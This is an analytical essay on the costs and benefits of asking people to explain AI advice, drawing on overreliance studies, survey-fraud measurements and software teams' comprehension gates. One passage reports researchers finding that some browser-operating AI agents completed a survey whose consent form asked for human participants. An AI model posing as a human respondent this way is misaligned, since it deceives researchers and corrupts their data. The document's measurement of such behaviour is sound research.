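If the lender's time is worth $40 an hour, 6.7 minutes cost about $4.50. If she is the better error-spotter, the prompt is worth using whenever a wrong decision costs more than about $75, as it does for most loans. For someone checking a chatbot's advice on a $5 purchase, the same skill is worth 30 cents, so the prompt is worth using only if it takes less than half a minute.

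If the prompt only makes the lender more doubtful, it loses money however quickly she answers it. Saving it for large loans would make this worse, because the loss grows with L. The extra checks that organisations want on their most important decisions make sense only if they help people tell right advice from wrong.

General doubt can still be worthwhile if the model is often wrong or if accepting wrong advice costs much more than rejecting right advice. With the same drops in acceptance, the doubtful lender breaks even when the model is wrong a third of the time, so a prompt might help with unusual applicants whom the model handles badly. The rule above uses the same L for both mistakes, but a default usually costs a lender more than a missed customer. In the example, general doubt saves money, before counting the cost of time, if accepting a wrong verdict costs more than twice as much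 as rejecting a right one.

As models improve, prompts become harder to justify. If the model were wrong about only 2 applicants in 100, the person who is better at spotting errors would gain 0.006L per case, and a wrong decision would have to cost about $750 for the prompt to be worth her time. These figures are all illustrative, because no experiment has yet measured a and b for an explanation prompt.

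### Why people skip the effort

The rule also assumes that the lender really tries to explain. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide how hard to check an AI by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. They tested this by asking 731 people which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time.

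Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The first four studies measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

| What the researchers changed | New participants | How often people accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the maze, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 squares | 340 | Without a path, more often in medium mazes than in small ones. Drawing the path helped only in the largest |
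| The path, written as a list of turns ("left, up, right") instead of drawn | 170 | More often than with a drawn path, and about as often as with no path |
| The path, which stopped at the wall or turned blue after it | 31 | Never, among the 15 people who saw the blue path |
| The bonus for each correct maze, 1 cent or 50 cents | 114 | Less often with the larger bonus |

In the fifth study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's path. They gave up more when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn path than for a list of turns.

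These results suggest that people are more careful when checking is easy or when they have something to lose from a mistake. An explanation prompt doesn't make checking easier, but it could work by making careless acceptance harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the cognitive forcing designs that Buçinca's team tested in this way. But the lender can accept a score carelessly if the screen lets her type "looks fine" and move on.

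A lender's incentives matter too. She has a reason to type "looks fine" if her bonus depends on how many files she closes, and a reason to look again if her manager reviews how her loans turn out.

It's hard to say how far the maze results apply to loans. The participants played a low-stakes game that some of them enjoyed, and they could see the AI's mistakes. A lender can't see an error in a credit score the same way. If nothing on her screen or in the file could reveal the error, paying her more to look for it wouldn't help.

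### Token answers and chatbot answers

The easiest way to get past a prompt is to write almost nothing. A lender can also copy the explanation on her screen or ask a chatbot to write one. When the prompt asks why the model gave a score, copying is the hardest of these to discourage because the correct answer is already on the screen.

Researchers who pay people to fill in surveys also get answers that were written by AI or pasted from elsewhere. Chromik and colleagues (2021) checked their 108 completed online sessions and excluded only one person, whose account of the model looked as if a bot had written it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this again in July and August 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted in an answer to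 every open question.

Of the 50 people from Prolific, the website Chromik and colleagues used, 8 percent were flagged, compared with 83.7 percent of the 49 people from Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk accounts had closely related internet addresses, so some may have belonged to people working together. Bonezzi and colleagues collected explanations of judges and algorithms on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, and anyone repeating their experiments there now might collect mostly chatbot text.

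Paid survey-takers have less reason than a lender to care about their answers, so these rates probably overstate what would happen in a bank. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged don't seem to have been saving time. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance. They may have wanted to avoid thinking, which an explanation prompt requires. They were also less likely to correctly answer a question that checked whether they had understood a paragraph of the survey (67 percent, compared with 91 percent of the others).

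When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, about 29 percent gave a bare "yes" or "no" to open questions or wrote something irrelevant, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. At least 27 percent may still have used a chatbot. On Prolific, flagged answers fell from 8 percent to none when people were asked not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance.

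AI agents that operate a web browser can fill in the whole form. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the basic survey. Perplexity's agent finished it in 21 of 30 attempts and Claude's in 17, while Gemini's always refused because the consent form asked for human participants.

If a lender has a chatbot answer the prompt, the prompt is in one respect worse than none, because her manager will find on file a clear, sensible explanation of the score and may conclude that somebody understood it.

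People may also get used to the prompt and stop thinking about it, which psychologists call habituation. Chromik and colleagues asked each person for only one account, so their study can't show how accounts change with repetition. In Wilson's second session, explaining a device again lowered students' ratings less than explaining one for the first time. The exercise may wear off, or the students may have had less overconfidence left to lose. They also did it only twice, a week apart, which is far less often than answering the same question every ten minutes.

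### Explaining code that an AI wrote

Software teams have begun asking for explanations as part of everyday work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. A programmer who accepts this code may not be able to explain it. To do so, she has to understand the code but not the AI that wrote it, so the task is closer to explaining a chatbot's answer than explaining the chatbot.

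*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on this loss of understanding, mostly articles by working programmers. Some of the programmers recommend "comprehension gates", which stop a developer from adding AI-written code to a project until she shows that she understands it. In one version, the AI tool quizzes her and won't save the change until she can explain it.

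The review collects programmers' recommendations but doesn't measure whether the gates prevent faults or how long they take. It does describe why people might avoid them. One source observes that "accepting AI-generated code is effortless" while understanding it takes work, so deadlines encourage people to accept it.

The amount of code is another obstacle. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of 203 surveyed developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code AI agents write. Developers who haven't read the code can't honestly explain it, so a gate works only if the changes are small enough to read. Several of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources recommend keeping changes that small.

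People who skip the explanation can also lose time later. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who accepted AI-written code without understanding it because this was faster. One student who later needed to change the code struggled with even the simplest syntax. The time cost c in the rule should therefore be the time a prompt takes minus any time it later saves that person or others.

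The main concern in open-source projects is the time of maintainers, the volunteers who review changes that strangers send in. Writing code used to take enough effort to discourage careless submissions. Now a contributor can produce a plausible change in minutes, and the maintainer has to work out whether it is any good. webpack's *Governance ai policy* calls unreviewed language model output an "extractive contribution" because it takes effort from the people who review it.

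Several projects have responded by asking contributors to explain their work themselves. DebOps' *LLM-Generated Contributions Policy* requires contributors to review, understand and be able to explain what they submit. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* says people should write the main text of their descriptions and replies themselves. codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* describes a project that, since February 2026, has required newcomers to request permission "in your own words, not written by AI" before proposing a change.

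Reviewers seem to want the people who submit AI-written code to explain it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 64.9 percent of the reviewers surveyed said they put off reviewing AI-written changes that came with vague or generic AI-written descriptions, and 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. When *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, 29.7 percent mentioned the lack of an accountable author who could explain or defend the code. These are opinions about who should do the work, and neither survey shows that requiring explanations improved the code.

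Larger organisations can reserve the effort for the systems that matter most. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Amazon, in a 90-day "code safety reset", required two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems and added a formal step for documentation and approval. This amounts to requiring written justification in high-stakes cases, which the rule above suggests is worth the effort if the reviewers can find faults.

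Bodkin and colleagues instead propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would pick a sample of an AI company's work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The developers would have to explain the work without help from an AI. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the team would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would bring heavier penalties.

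This design deals with several of the problems above. The developers can't hand the questions to a chatbot, a token answer fails the audit, and they have a reason to understand all their work because they don't know which part the auditors will choose. Bodkin and colleagues expect sampling to keep the overhead modest. That is plausible, but an audit takes time from the auditors and everyone they question. It also comes after the work is done, when a lender's mistake about one applicant would already have cost money.

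### Who pays the most

The averages hide differences between people. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard gained the most from cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a hint of the opposite pattern when they made the AI's advice easier to check by drawing its path through a maze. In an unplanned analysis of the medium-sized mazes, this reduced overreliance more among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. They found no such difference in the largest mazes, where they had predicted one. If both patterns are real, a compulsory text box mostly helps people who would have thought about the advice anyway, and a clearer display would do more for the rest.

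A prompt that requires writing also takes longer for people who work in a second language, and it may measure their English more than their understanding. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so their experiments can't show how large this burden is. Attempts to catch chatbot-written answers could add to the burden. Xu and Malkin's method can't distinguish an answer written by a chatbot from one that a person wrote and had a chatbot correct for grammar. A bank that used the same method would flag a lender who drafts in Polish and pastes in a translation. Letting people speak their answers, or predict the model's next score instead, would avoid much of this burden.

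Doctors and nurses have the least time to spare. A written account that takes 6.7 minutes would use almost half of a 15-minute appointment, and that figure comes from people with no other tasks or waiting patients. A doctor in a hurry is also likely to write whatever will dismiss the prompt. A single exercise before she starts using the system, with a one-line question on the few cases where the AI often goes wrong, would take far less time and effort than a prompt at every appointment.
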